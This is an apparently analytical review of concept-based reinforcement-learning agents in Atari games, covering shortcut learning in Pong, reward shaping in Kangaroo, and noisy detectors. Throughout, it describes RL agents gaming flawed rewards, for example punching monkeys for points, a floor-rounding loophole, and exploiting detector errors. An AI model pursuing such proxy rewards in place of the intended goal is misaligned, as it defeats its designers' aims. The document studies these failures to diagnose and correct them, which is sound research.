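The evidence for a different goal is stronger in Kangaroo. Agents can earn more by punching monkeys than by rescuing the joey, and their scores collapsed when there were no monkeys to punch. This is consistent with agents that never learned to climb to the top. But the reward in the original game encouraged punching monkeys, so the altered game exposed an ill-defined reward rather than a shortcut. The lower score alone does not show whether the problem is the reward or a shortcut.

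A tester cannot conclude that an agent is twice as misaligned because its score falls twice as far. HackAtari points out that its changes to the games have no common scale of difficulty. It also warns that developers may eventually tune their agents to these particular changes, which would make good results less meaningful.

An agent that keeps its score when a game is altered has been shown to handle only that alteration. IMPALA coped with the lazy opponent in Pong but lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the comparison with people. Testers who don't suspect that an agent relies on a cue are unlikely to write the alteration that would expose it. In Pong, that suspicion came from reading the tree.

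## Which misaligned goals an expert has corrected

The decision tree showed that the Pong agent was wrongly relying on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the agent's list of objects, so the policy could no longer respond to it, and trained a new agent that could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the opponent hidden. In Kangaroo, the agent had the information it needed, but punching monkeys earned more points than rescuing the joey, so the researchers added a reward to change which behaviour was most rewarded.

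### Pong: removing the opponent

Hiding the opponent doesn't change the guided agent's input, which never includes the opponent's position, so the agent was almost certain to pass that test. The more informative result is that it learned to win about as well as the unguided agents. According to Delfosse and colleagues, it can do so just by playing steep shots, which are hard for the opponent to catch.

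Pruning also removes legitimate uses of the same information. A good player looks at the opponent to decide where to aim, and the guided agent can no longer do that. This does little harm in Pong because steep shots beat the computer opponent so often, but it might matter more against an opponent that defended better.

An expert could instead leave the opponent visible and change the training game so that copying it no longer works. *JAXtari* (2026), an easily modified suite of Atari games, includes a version of Pong in which the opponent moves at random. An agent that copied this opponent would miss most balls, but it could still learn to aim away from the opponent. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agents by moving the coin in only 2% of levels, so using the random opponent in a small share of Pong games might also be enough. A large share could be harmful, because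 an agent doesn't need steep shots to beat a random opponent.

### Would a reward for staying near the ball be enough?

The expert reward for keeping the paddle near the ball does not remove the need for pruning. The ball and the opponent are almost always at the same height, so an agent that copies the opponent also collects most of this reward.

Suppose the weight is −0.001 per pixel, as in the earlier example. A paddle that copies the opponent is typically about four pixels from the ball, so its discounted penalty over a 60-step attempt is about 0.18. A paddle that stays 30 pixels away has a penalty of 1.36. By this rough calculation, copying the opponent achieves about 87% of the improvement that perfect tracking would bring.

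The remaining 0.18 still gives the agent a stronger incentive to use the ball than the score does. An error of four pixels usually doesn't change the score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the copying paddle misses about one ball in twenty, which lowers its discounted return by roughly 0.025 per attempt. On these assumptions, the added reward makes the incentive to follow the ball several times larger. With a weight ten times smaller, it would add less incentive than the score already provides.

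Even then, the agent might not give up the shortcut completely. It could rely mostly on the opponent and use the ball for small corrections, in which case it would play worse once the opponent was hidden.

Delfosse and colleagues report that agents with the ball-distance reward "do not rely on the enemy to master the game". They don't give these agents' scores in the altered games or say whether the agents could still see the opponent. If the researchers had already pruned the opponent from the agents' input, the agents could not have relied on it under any reward, so the finding would not show that the ball-distance reward made a difference.

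A proper test would train agents with the added reward and the full set of concepts, then run them in altered games without further training. These games could use the lazy opponent, but the random opponent in *JAXtari* would be a stricter test because its position never gives information about the ball during a rally. An agent that had learned to follow the ball should play well against it, while one that relied on both the ball and the opponent's position should lose some of its skill.

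### What a reward and pruning can each change

If two policies choose the same action in every situation that occurs in training, they earn the same total under any reward, so an added reward can favour one over the other only where they act differently. There was no such difference in CoinRun's original training levels. In Pong, following the ball and following the opponent differ by a few pixels, and that small difference allows an added reward to favour one of them.

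Pruning does not depend on such differences. An agent cannot relearn the shortcut once the opponent is removed from its inputs, whereas an agent that is only given an added reward may keep using it.

On their conference poster, Delfosse and colleagues divide the work the same way, using pruning to correct shortcuts and added rewards to address sparse rewards and difficult credit assignment. In the paper's appendix, they are more optimistic about rewards, writing that a reward can also mitigate shortcuts if it "necessitate[s] the genuine objective's consideration". The reward for staying near the ball does not quite meet this condition, because an agent can earn most of it without considering the ball.

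Pruning the inputs helps much less when the reward is at fault. The poster shows part of a decision tree from an unguided agent in Kangaroo. The tree already uses the horizontal distance to the joey, along with the vertical distance to a ladder, and the agent punches when the nearest monkey is less than seven pixels away. Hiding the monkeys would not have made rescuing the joey more rewarding, and it would have left the kangaroo unable to defend itself.

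Pruning also applies to actions, so an expert could have removed the punch altogether. The researchers cut the 18 possible actions in Kangaroo to eight, discarding every combination of a punch with a movement. They kept the plain punch, so the guided agent could still fight.

### Kangaroo: a reward for following the route

The main text of the paper describes the expert reward in Kangaroo as based on the distance between the mother and the joey. The code in the appendix does something else. At every step it works as follows:

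1. It looks up the player's position and height. It does not look up the joey.
2. It calculates the floor as the player's vertical position minus the player's height minus 16, divided by 48 and rounded up. The top floor is 0 and the bottom floor is 3.
3. If the episode has just started or the player has just crashed, the reward is 0 and the remaining lines do not apply.
4. On an even-numbered floor, the reward is the number of pixels the player has moved to the left since the previous step. On an odd-numbered floor, it is the number of pixels moved to the right. Movement in the wrong direction gives a negative reward of the same size.
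5. It adds a fifth of the number of pixels the player has moved up, or subtracts a fifth of the number it has moved down.

For example, a kangaroo on the bottom floor that walks three pixels to the right receives a reward of 3, and one that climbs four pixels up a ladder receives 0.8. Standing still gives no reward on any floor, so this reward avoids the fault that made the Skiing agent stop between the flags.

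Rewarding movement along the route suits this game better than rewarding closeness to the joey, because on some floors the kangaroo has to move away from the joey to reach the next ladder. A penalty on straight-line distance to the joey would discourage those steps.

The disadvantage is that the goal exists only in the expert's description of the building. If an altered game placed the joey on a lower floor, the same code would still reward the kangaroo for climbing to the top. The policy may have learned to follow the route rather than to reach the joey, as the agents in CoinRun learned to run to the wall. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in the original game. Moving the joey would show which goal the agent had learned, but the researchers do not report such a test.

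### What the Kangaroo scores show

With this reward, the guided agents reached a level completion score of 100%. The unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents did not complete the levels. The table shows how many game points each kind of agent earned, with human-normalised scores calculated from them:

| Player | Game points | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Guided SCoBots | 4,050 ± 218 | 134 |
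| Unguided SCoBots | 2,777 ± 1,332 | 91 |
| Pixel agents | 790 ± 281 | 25 |
| Pixel agents on an older version of the game | 13,297 ± 1,111 | 444 |
| Reference human | 3,035 | 100 |
| Random play | 52 | 0 |

The guided agents also earned about 46% more points than the unguided ones, and their three training runs gave much more consistent results. After 20 million frames, the unguided agents had neither achieved the rescue nor gained a higher score by forgoing it.

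Delfosse and colleagues write that the deep agents achieve relatively high scores without completing the levels. That description fits the unguided SCoBots, but the pixel agent scored 790 points, only a quarter of the human score. It may have been unable to climb, so its failure to reach the joey is poor evidence that it was pursuing a different goal.

The score of 13,297 is better evidence that fighting can earn more points than rescuing. These pixel agents also trained for 20 million frames, but on the older version of the game, which is easier. Only the newer version overrides the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats the previous action. The agents also trained on clipped rewards, so a punch and a rescue counted the same during training, however many points the game awarded for each. Clipping makes frequent small rewards more attractive than they would be under the real score.

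High scores are also possible with the random repetition. Under that condition, the pixel agent, which had trained on ten times as many frames, scored 13,525 in the original game and nothing without the monkeys and coconuts. Its points probably came from fighting, and it scored more than three times as much as the guided SCoBots. An agent that maximised the score would therefore probably behave differently from the guided agents.

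As in Skiing, the researchers also pruned the guided agents, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the added reward. Pruning makes climbing easier to learn, and it cut the training time in this game by more than two-thirds. It does not by itself make climbing more rewarding, so the added reward was probably necessary. Training agents with the same pruning but no added reward would show how much the reward contributed.

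It is also not certain what the guided agents were maximising. The paper defines the total reward as the game's points plus the expert reward. In *Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent SCoBot*, the instructions for running the code, GitHub host k4ntz uses two reward options, "env" and "human", but does not explain whether "human" includes the game's points. If it did not, the guided agents had no reason to punch monkeys except to clear the way, and their 4,050 points were a by-product of climbing.

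### Did the reward change the best policy?

By the shaping theorem, adding a reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) cannot make an agent rescue instead of fight if fighting is the best policy under the original reward. The Kangaroo reward has almost this form. If Φ measures progress along the route, the reward for each step is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the change in progress. It differs from the theorem's form in lacking the discount factor γ, in what happens when the kangaroo returns to the start, and in how the program determines the floor.

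The missing discount factor has the smallest effect. The reward can be split into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is potential-based and harmless. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, the remainder adds 1% of the current progress to the reward at every step. Suppose each of the four floors requires a 100-pixel walk and each of the three climbs is 48 pixels high. A complete route then gives a progress of 400 for walking and about 29 for climbing. Near the joey, the remainder is worth about 4.3 points per step, so it favours staying high up in the building.

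How the code handles returns to the start matters more. A true potential would subtract all 429 points when the kangaroo went back to the bottom, but the code gives 0 after a crash. An agent that loses a life near the top therefore keeps everything it has earned and can earn it again on the next life. This is a flaw because the program rewards a climb equally whether it ends in a fall or a rescue.

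A similar thing happens after a successful rescue, with better consequences. If the next level starts with the kangaroo directly below the joey's old position, the code subtracts only the 29 points for height. The agent keeps the 400 points for walking and can earn them again on the new level. The expert has in effect added a bonus of about 400 points for each completed level. Because this bonus is not potential-based, it can make the rescue the best policy in cases where a potential-based bonus could not.

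Whether the expert reward made rescuing better than fighting depends on how much total reward each brings. An agent that moves three pixels per step and completes one level after another gets close to 3 points per step from the expert, or about 300 after discounting, on top of the game's own points for the rescue. Suppose that fighting brings 200 points every 50 steps, which is 4 per step or about 400 after discounting. With the expert reward, rescuing would then be better if the game itself gave more than 1 point per step for it. These rates are invented, but they show that the expert reward is large enough to change the ranking.

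The rule for determining the floor creates another possible loophole. When a kangaroo 24 pixels tall stands on the bottom floor at a vertical position of 148, the formula gives 2.25, which rounds up to 3, so moving right earns a reward. If the kangaroo jumps 12 pixels, the formula gives exactly 2, so moving left earns a reward instead. The kangaroo could collect 20 points by moving ten pixels right on the ground and ten pixels left in the air, ending where it started.

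A potential-based reward would total zero over such a loop, before discounting. The printed reward behaves this way only if the kangaroo always changes floors at the same ladder, because then the progress at the end of one floor matches the progress at the start of the next. Whether the loophole exists in the real game depends on how high and far the kangaroo can jump. The guided agents completed their levels, so if it exists, they did not exploit it instead of finishing.

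Two explanations remain for the success in Kangaroo. The expert may have changed which policy is best, or may only have helped the agents find the ladders before they became good at fighting. The second is plausible because even the unguided agents were far from the best possible score after 20 million frames.

An experiment could test whether the expert's reward worked by guiding learning or by changing the objective. The expert would turn the same measure of progress into a true potential-based reward, which includes the discount factor and takes back all progress whenever the agent returns to the start. If the agents still rescued the joey, guidance during learning would be enough to explain the result. If longer training led them back to the monkeys, the original reward had probably worked by changing the objective. A correction that only affects early learning may disappear with longer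 training, while a change to the objective should last.

### Goals that this kind of feedback cannot reach

An expert can only reward or prune what the concepts express. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent has to find its way through a maze that their object lists don't represent. The straight-line distance to a ghost may be small even though a wall makes the ghost harmless for the moment. Changing the weight on that distance can't distinguish this ghost from an equally close one with a clear path to the agent.

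Goals that concern a longer stretch of behaviour are also difficult, because the relational concepts cover at most each object's present and previous positions. An expert could use them to penalise standing close to a monkey, but not to ask for a kangaroo that fights only when a monkey has blocked its way for several seconds. The researchers mention 2023 work by Lin Guan and others that lets users build rewards from properties of behaviour over time. In Kangaroo, the researchers had to go beyond their own list of concepts, since their code also has to check whether the player has just crashed.

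An expert has no reason to correct a misaligned goal that nobody has noticed. An expert who prunes many concepts may remove a shortcut by accident, but the opponent in Pong looks relevant to anyone who knows the game. Without the evidence from the tree, a careful expert would probably have left it in.

A general rule about inputs, such as giving positions relative to a chosen object, can prevent some failures that no one has noticed. Derstroff and colleagues also tested their agents on altered games not used in training. Agents that received relative positions lost 4% of their score, while agents with the same network but ordinary screen coordinates lost 30%. No expert had inspected or corrected either group. The researchers measured these losses from the lowest possible score, so the 4% is not comparable with the 20% that SCoBots lost in the earlier tests, which used random play as the baseline.

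This rule makes it harder for an agent to depend on where on the screen something happens. It would not have prevented the shortcut in Pong, because the unguided SCoBots used the difference in height between the two paddles, which relative positions include. It also cannot repair an ill-defined reward, since a monkey is worth the same number of points whether positions are relative or absolute. The designer still needs some knowledge of the task to choose a suitable reference object.

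Finally, the expert's own aim may be wrong, as it was in the first reward for Skiing. One modification of Pong in *JAXtari* gives the player 2 points for accelerating the ball, twice as much as for winning a point. An expert might choose such a bonus to encourage sharp shots, but an agent that could keep a rally going would earn more by prolonging it than by winning, while still following the expert's feedback correctly.

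Delfosse and colleagues assume that the user has "adequate knowledge and positive intentions". They acknowledge that a malicious user could align an agent with a harmful goal in the same way, but argue that others could detect this by inspecting the policy. That gives some protection if someone with different aims reads the policy tree. But the tree contains only conditions and actions, and after training the agent no longer includes the weights that shaped it. A reader who finds a rule for punching nearby monkeys still has to work out whether the kangaroo is defending itself on the way to the joey or collecting points.

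## What the method needs from its concepts

A policy that works only on named concepts loses everything else in the image, so one might expect it to play worse. Delfosse and colleagues found little sign of this. Their agents reached these average scores after 20 million frames of training:

| Game | Unguided SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Pixel agents | Reference human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
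| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The unguided agents beat the pixel agents in seven games, tied in Skiing and did slightly worse in Freeway. Several of these leads are smaller than the spread between training runs, but in Asterix the unguided agents scored more than twice as much as the pixel agents. Delfosse and colleagues' conclusion that SCoBots do at least as well as pixel agents in every game is roughly true of the unguided agents, but the guided ones did much worse than the pixel agents in Boxing.

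However, SCoBots received object positions from the game's memory, while the pixel agents had to learn to find the objects. Training was also shorter than the usual 200 million frames reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, and the pixel agents might have gained more than SCoBots from the extra time.

Concepts also take time to compute. Unguided SCoBots took about 15% longer to train than pixel agents on average, and more than twice as long in Seaquest, because the program computes the relations one after another. With pruning, SCoBots took about 30% less time to train than pixel agents.

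### Pruning too much

The guided agents' loss of 28 points in Boxing is much larger than the spread between runs. Since they apparently had no expert reward in this game, pruning is the likely cause. Boxing was the only one of the nine games in which the researchers removed the objects' previous positions, and they removed speed and velocity too. The guided agents therefore had both boxers' current positions as input, but not the direction either was moving.

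Grandien and colleagues later trained Boxing agents with the same selection of concepts. Even with accurate object lists, pruning cut the score from 93.0 to 78.8 for a network with two hidden layers, and from 97.0 to 47.4 for a network with one. Each figure comes from a single training run, but both networks did worse. Restoring only the previous positions would show whether the missing motion information explains the lower scores.

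The drop in Tennis from 2.4 to 0.0 is weaker evidence of over-pruning, because the unguided score had a standard deviation of 3.6. Strangely, the guided score did not vary at all between runs. Random play loses by almost 24 points, so an agent that avoided starting a rally would score much better without learning to play. Delfosse and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes the same trade-off for object lists in general. Too much information encourages shortcuts, and too little leaves out details the task requires. Its method, OCCAM, hides every pixel outside the objects and passes the remaining image to an ordinary network. No expert has to choose which properties to keep, but the method also provides no named quantities to reward.

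### Why trees need relations more than networks do

Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents without the relation extractor, so that the action selector received only the objects' own properties. The decision trees' scores fell in six of the nine games. The neural networks' scores changed significantly only in Seaquest.

A network can subtract one position from another by itself, but each comparison in a tree involves a single number. In Pong, checking whether the ball is above or below the paddle takes one comparison if the tree has the vertical distance between them as a concept. Without that concept, the tree has to divide the paddle's possible heights into bands and compare the ball's height with a different threshold in each. To be accurate to within eight pixels over a range of 156, it needs ten bands and 19 comparisons.

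The Seaquest result is hard to interpret because the guided agents in that game had no relations to begin with. Either the test used a different set of concepts, or the paper's list of pruned concepts contains a mistake.

### Detecting objects from pixels

Delfosse and colleagues imitated an object extractor less accurate than the game's memory by making theirs miss objects 5% of the time and adding random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents trained with these errors did about as well as agents trained without them in every game except Kangaroo.

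A three-pixel error in position is small next to a paddle 16 pixels tall, but it leads to larger errors in relations computed from positions. Velocity, for example, is the difference between two positions. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 pixels. The measured velocity of a ball that moves four pixels per step would then have the wrong sign about one time in six. The networks apparently worked despite these errors, perhaps because they get a new measurement a moment later.

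The researchers tested only neural action selectors in this way. A tree might do worse, since a small error near a threshold can change which branch it takes. The researchers also do not explain the drop in Kangaroo or state whether the program computed that game's expert reward from the noisy positions. If it did, the errors affected the agent's reward as well as its input.

Real detectors make less random mistakes. Grandien and colleagues trained one on 2,048 short sequences of frames from random play, without telling it where the objects were. A second program sorted the detected objects into categories, and a third matched each object with its position in the previous frame. The table shows scores for agents with two hidden layers:

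| Source of objects | Action selector | Pong, all relations | Pong, pruned | Boxing, all relations | Boxing, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Network | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Trained detector | Network | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Game memory | If-then rules | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
| Trained detector | If-then rules | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

In Pong, a network with the trained detector did about as well as the pixel agents, which scored 16.4. The complete system, which combines the detector with readable rules, still scored 14.4. But networks with only one hidden layer scored at most 5.4 with the same detector.

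The results for Boxing were much worse. With all relations, the network's score fell from 93.0 to 65.0, although artificial noise had not noticeably affected its score in this game. The tracking program may be part of the cause. The researchers warn that it can fail when objects overlap for several frames, which could happen in Boxing because the boxers have to get close to land a punch.

In Skiing, Grandien and colleagues tested only the object detector. It correctly identified about four objects in five and often labeled trees as the skier, so a reward that an expert based on the skier's distance from the flags would sometimes use a tree's distance instead.

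*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested two general-purpose vision models, SAM2 and Cutie, on 26 Atari games. Agents that used the detected objects did substantially better than ordinary agents in games where the vision models consistently found every object that mattered. When detection was incomplete, they did about as well as ordinary agents.

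### Rewarding the error

A wrong concept can make a policy choose badly, but a wrong concept in the reward also changes what the agent learns to pursue. Suppose a detector reports a quantity as g + e, where g is the true value and e is the error. With a weight of α, the expert reward becomes

α(g + e) = αg + αe

and the agent earns αe for the error itself. If the error averages zero wherever the agent goes, it adds nothing to any policy's expected return and only makes learning noisier. The danger comes from errors that the agent can influence, because it can then earn more by seeking out situations in which the detector errs in its favour.

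In Pong, for example, when the detector misses the ball, the program treats the ball's distance from the paddle as zero. With a weight of −0.001 and a true gap of 30 pixels, the agent avoids a penalty of 0.03 in each missed frame. If the detector missed the ball at random in 5% of frames, the average penalty would shrink by 5%, and following the ball would still be the best way to reduce it. But if the detector always missed the ball in one corner of the screen, the agent could reduce its penalty by sending the ball there.

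Agents do exploit such errors. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an agent dug for gold using an imperfect detector that estimated whether each square contained any. One method treated every reading as independent evidence, and agents that used it usually dug in the same square repeatedly. If the detector gave an empty square a 20% chance of containing gold, ten such readings would raise the estimate to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A method that accounted for the connection between repeated readings was much more robust.

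SCoBots lack the protection of potential-based shaping, which would limit the damage from detector errors because its guarantee holds even when the potential is wrong. A detector that always makes the same mistake in the same state could slow learning but not change which policy is best. If the errors were random, keeping this guarantee would require the program to measure each state once and use the same value when the agent enters and leaves it.

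Other researchers have studied the problem with reward machines, which keep track of past events and set the reward based on them. For example, a reward machine can reward the agent for reaching a door only after it has picked up the key. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats the true events as hidden facts that the agent has to estimate, and shows that simpler approaches can fail. Parac and Nodari (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learned the machine itself from noisy event records, giving priority to the less uncertain ones. Their agents did about as well as agents with handmade reward machines. Neither paper tested a weighted sum of distances, but a program with an estimate of a measurement's uncertainty could similarly reduce that measurement's influence on the reward.

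### Learning what a relation means

An expert has to define relations as well as choose them, and the same words may need different definitions in different games. Shindo and colleagues point out that "left of the ladder" in Kangaroo should mean left of it on the same floor, while in Seaquest the player can be left of a diver at any depth. Their system, GRAIL, learns each relation's meaning with a small network that takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects and returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The agent uses these numbers in rules such as "move right if left of a ladder".

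If the networks learned only from reward, they could confuse left with right, because nothing would tie the names to their usual meanings. To help prevent this, GRAIL penalises each network during training for departing from the language model's rough definition, comparing the two at 49 × 49 offsets. The penalty can fade as training goes on.

Shindo and colleagues first tested the relations in simplified games without enemies, where the agent earned reward only for major achievements. The language models were GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, both of which newer models have since overtaken:

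| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| No relations (pixel agent) | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, combining a language model's definitions with reward nearly matched the experts, but neither was enough alone. In Seaquest, reward alone came close to matching the experts.

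The agents in Kangaroo improved as their relations moved away from the language model's version, but too much freedom to change them caused errors, typically when the penalty was weak. "Left of ladder" was sometimes true beside a ladder on a different floor, and "on ladder" was too strong near the top of the building. Shindo and colleagues suggest that the large reward for reaching the top distorted "on ladder".

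This distortion matters if an expert reuses the learned relations in a reward. A positive weight on "on ladder" would reward the agent for being near the top, whether or not it was on a ladder. GRAIL does not use its relations this way, but it makes such mistakes easy to see. Each relation depends on only two numbers, so researchers can draw it as a map over the screen.

In the full games, with the relations frozen, a higher score did not always mean more rescues. GRAIL with Claude earned the most points in Kangaroo, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, against 3.48 times with the experts' definitions. In Seaquest, the agent scored highest with the experts' definitions, 4,706, but never completed a rescue of all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o averaged 1.05 such rescues per game. Even with better definitions, the agent therefore still needs a reward that favours the intended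 goal. GRAIL also depends on object lists from the game's memory and on rules that a language model writes in advance.

### Choosing concepts automatically

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of concepts. Their concepts are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the paddle is above a certain height. A concept is relevant to decisions if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that require different actions. They measure how different two states are by

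D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

which is the largest difference in expected return for any single action. Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts with an ordinary trained policy and estimates of Q. It then picks a fixed number of concepts from a list of candidates, so that states which look the same in terms of these concepts differ as little as possible.

If ε is the largest difference that remains, a policy using the selected concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in expected return. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this limit is 20,000 times ε, so it is useful only if ε is tiny.

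In experiments, Raman and colleagues compared DRS with three simpler methods over six runs, letting each method select a quarter of the candidate concepts. When the concept values were always correct, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in balancing a pole on a cart, 44% in simulated insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world with a key and a door, and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. In the grid world, DRS consistently selected concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which two of the simpler methods left out.

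The number of concepts and their accuracy both limit performance. On a scale from 0 to 100, the pole-balancing agents scored at most 38 with two concepts and at most 43 with 85% accuracy. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, they reached 77. Raman and colleagues prove that even when average accuracy is high, rare errors in the wrong place can make the two most different states look identical.

The paper also reports benefits for "human-AI collaboration", but the human helper was simulated by a program that corrected a random half of the concepts while the agent was acting. A real helper would make mistakes and take time to respond. The researchers undertrained most of the agents to leave room for improvement. After the corrections, DRS was ahead of the alternatives by 87% in the grid world and 40% in pole balancing, but by only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. Much of the lead in pole balancing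 came from the better selection of concepts, since correcting half of them raised DRS's own score by only 7%.

Automatic selection would probably not have removed the shortcut in Pong, because the original game alone gives little basis for choosing the ball's height over the opponent's.

### Concepts without names

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) derives concepts from a trained network instead of writing them by hand. For Go on a 7 × 7 board, a clustering program sorts the network's internal responses to board positions into 64 groups. A new policy then receives only the position's group number.

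To test whether the groups affect play, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced each position's group number with five others in turn. The agent's move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. The group number is the policy's only information about the board, so this result shows that different groups often lead to different moves, but not that a group corresponds to an idea a person would recognise.

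Pravetz also made the agent play random legal moves whenever a position from a particular group came up. This cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8% for group 16, which covered 15.4% of positions, but only to 90.6% for the most common group, which covered 33.0%. An expert could use such a test to decide which concepts to inspect first. But the opponent here was easy to exploit, and a policy that chose the same action in every position won 97.2% of its games. The drop for group 16 may therefore have come from disrupting a simple routine rather than from losing a strategy.

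An expert could reward the agent for being in group 16 but would first have to work out what the group means. The groups also partly change when the clustering starts from a different random seed.

The method failed in the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The original agent earned 15.1 points per life, but the version with 64 groups earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the groups do not capture the ball's motion, so frames in the same group can require opposite moves. The pruned Boxing agents had a milder form of this problem because they also lacked information about motion.

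### When distances and speeds are not enough

Some tasks are hard to describe with distances and speeds, even if every measurement is exact. In Ms. Pac-Man, distance cannot distinguish a ghost behind a wall from an equally close ghost with a clear path to the player. Learned relations like GRAIL's would not help, even with more training, because they also depend only on the offset between two objects.

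As in Kangaroo, a penalty on straight-line distance would discourage necessary detours, and the agent might get stuck against a wall with a dot on the other side. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding path-finding methods such as A*, which finds the shortest route. The length of that route would be a much better concept than straight-line distance, but the program would need a map of the walls to compute it.

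Ms. Pac-Man also requires colour, which distinguishes dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones that the player can eat. The player should avoid dangerous ghosts and chase vulnerable ones, so the weight on distance would have to change sign with the ghost's colour. Adding colour as a separate term in the weighted sum would not do this. An expert could write a function that multiplies the distance by 1 for a dangerous ghost and by −1 for a vulnerable one, and give the result a positive weight. But the agent would then earn more reward at every step when a dangerous ghost is far away than when it is near, so it might hide in a corner instead of collecting dots.

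## Feedback from people and from language models

Delfosse and colleagues provided the expert feedback themselves, and their conference paper's checklist states that the work involved no human-subjects research. Their results therefore do not show how long it takes a person to give this kind of feedback, how often experts make mistakes or whether two experts would choose the same weights. Mistakes seem easy to make, since even people who knew the game and the software well needed a second attempt at the rewards for Skiing. The volunteers in the HackAtari study played games but did not train agents, and Raman and colleagues used a program to correct concepts. Evidence about human trainers has to come from other tasks, and much of it concerns a different kind of feedback.

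### Ratings, from TAMER to GUIDE

A person who watches an agent can rate what it does without explaining why. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, accepts ratings of −1, 0 and 1. It learns to predict the rating of each action and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not use the environment reward or account for later ratings. Deep TAMER, from 2018, does the same with a deep network, so it can work from images.

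Unlike ordinary rewards, trainers' ratings depend on the agent's current ability, as James MacGlashan and others showed in a 2017 study that Bahrpeyma describes. A move that earns praise at first may earn nothing once the agent makes it routinely. Their method, COACH, therefore treats a rating as an estimate of the action's *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do. If an action is worth 10 and the agent's usual choices are worth 6 on average, the advantage is 4. Once the agent always takes that action, its usual choice is also worth 10 and the advantage is 0.

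Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, nevertheless used ratings as rewards, and added them to the environment reward:

r_t = r_t^hf + r_t^env

Here r_t^hf is the human feedback at step t. The sum has the same form as the total reward in SCoBots, with a person's judgement in place of the weighted concepts. While the agent plays, the trainer can give any rating between −1 and 1 by moving a mouse pointer inside a window. People react late, so the program assigns each rating to what the agent was doing one second earlier, or two seconds earlier in the slowest game. During this time, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and it supplies them after the trainer stops so that training can continue.

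Zhang and colleagues point out that most earlier studies had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks and paid them $20 per session. The agents learned three games from images:

- In Bowling, a modified Atari game, the agent rolls ten balls and receives a reward for the pins it knocks down.
- In Find Treasure, it searches a maze of which it can see only the parts it has explored. Reaching the treasure gives 10, and every step costs 1.
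- In Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch an opponent that runs away, with the same rewards.

The researchers allowed ten minutes for human feedback and another ten for training with the predicted ratings. In Bowling, the guided agents did only slightly better than DDPG, a standard method that learned from the environment reward alone. In the two mazes, their success rates were up to 30% higher than DDPG's, and they reached DDPG's level in half the time. After two minutes of feedback, they were exploring the maze faster than DDPG, although DDPG's exploration later caught up.

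The average over all 50 trainers was also up to 40 percentage points higher than that of an improved version of Deep TAMER. That comparison does not isolate the benefit of finer ratings, because Deep TAMER also does not use the environment reward and looks only one step ahead.

For the two mazes, the researchers also wrote a dense reward by hand. It rewarded exploration while the target was out of sight and closeness once the target was visible, much as an expert reward in a SCoBot might. They regard it as an upper limit on what ratings can achieve, because it has no noise or delay. Agents approached this limit when their trainers were among the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests. So where someone knows which distances matter, ten minutes of ratings could replace the handwritten reward but did not improve on it.

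The cognitive tests covered reaction time, spatial reasoning and prediction of movement. People who did better on them tended to train better agents, and two tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes were the strongest indicators. The choice of trainer therefore matters, but this correlation does not show that spatial skill itself makes someone a better trainer.

The rewards in the mazes also happened to limit the damage a careless trainer could do. A rating cannot exceed 1 and each step carries a penalty of 1, so an agent that waits beside the treasure earns at most 0 in total, while taking the treasure gives 10. In a game without a penalty per step, a trainer who kept praising the agent for being close to the treasure could teach it to stay there.

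### Ratings that drift

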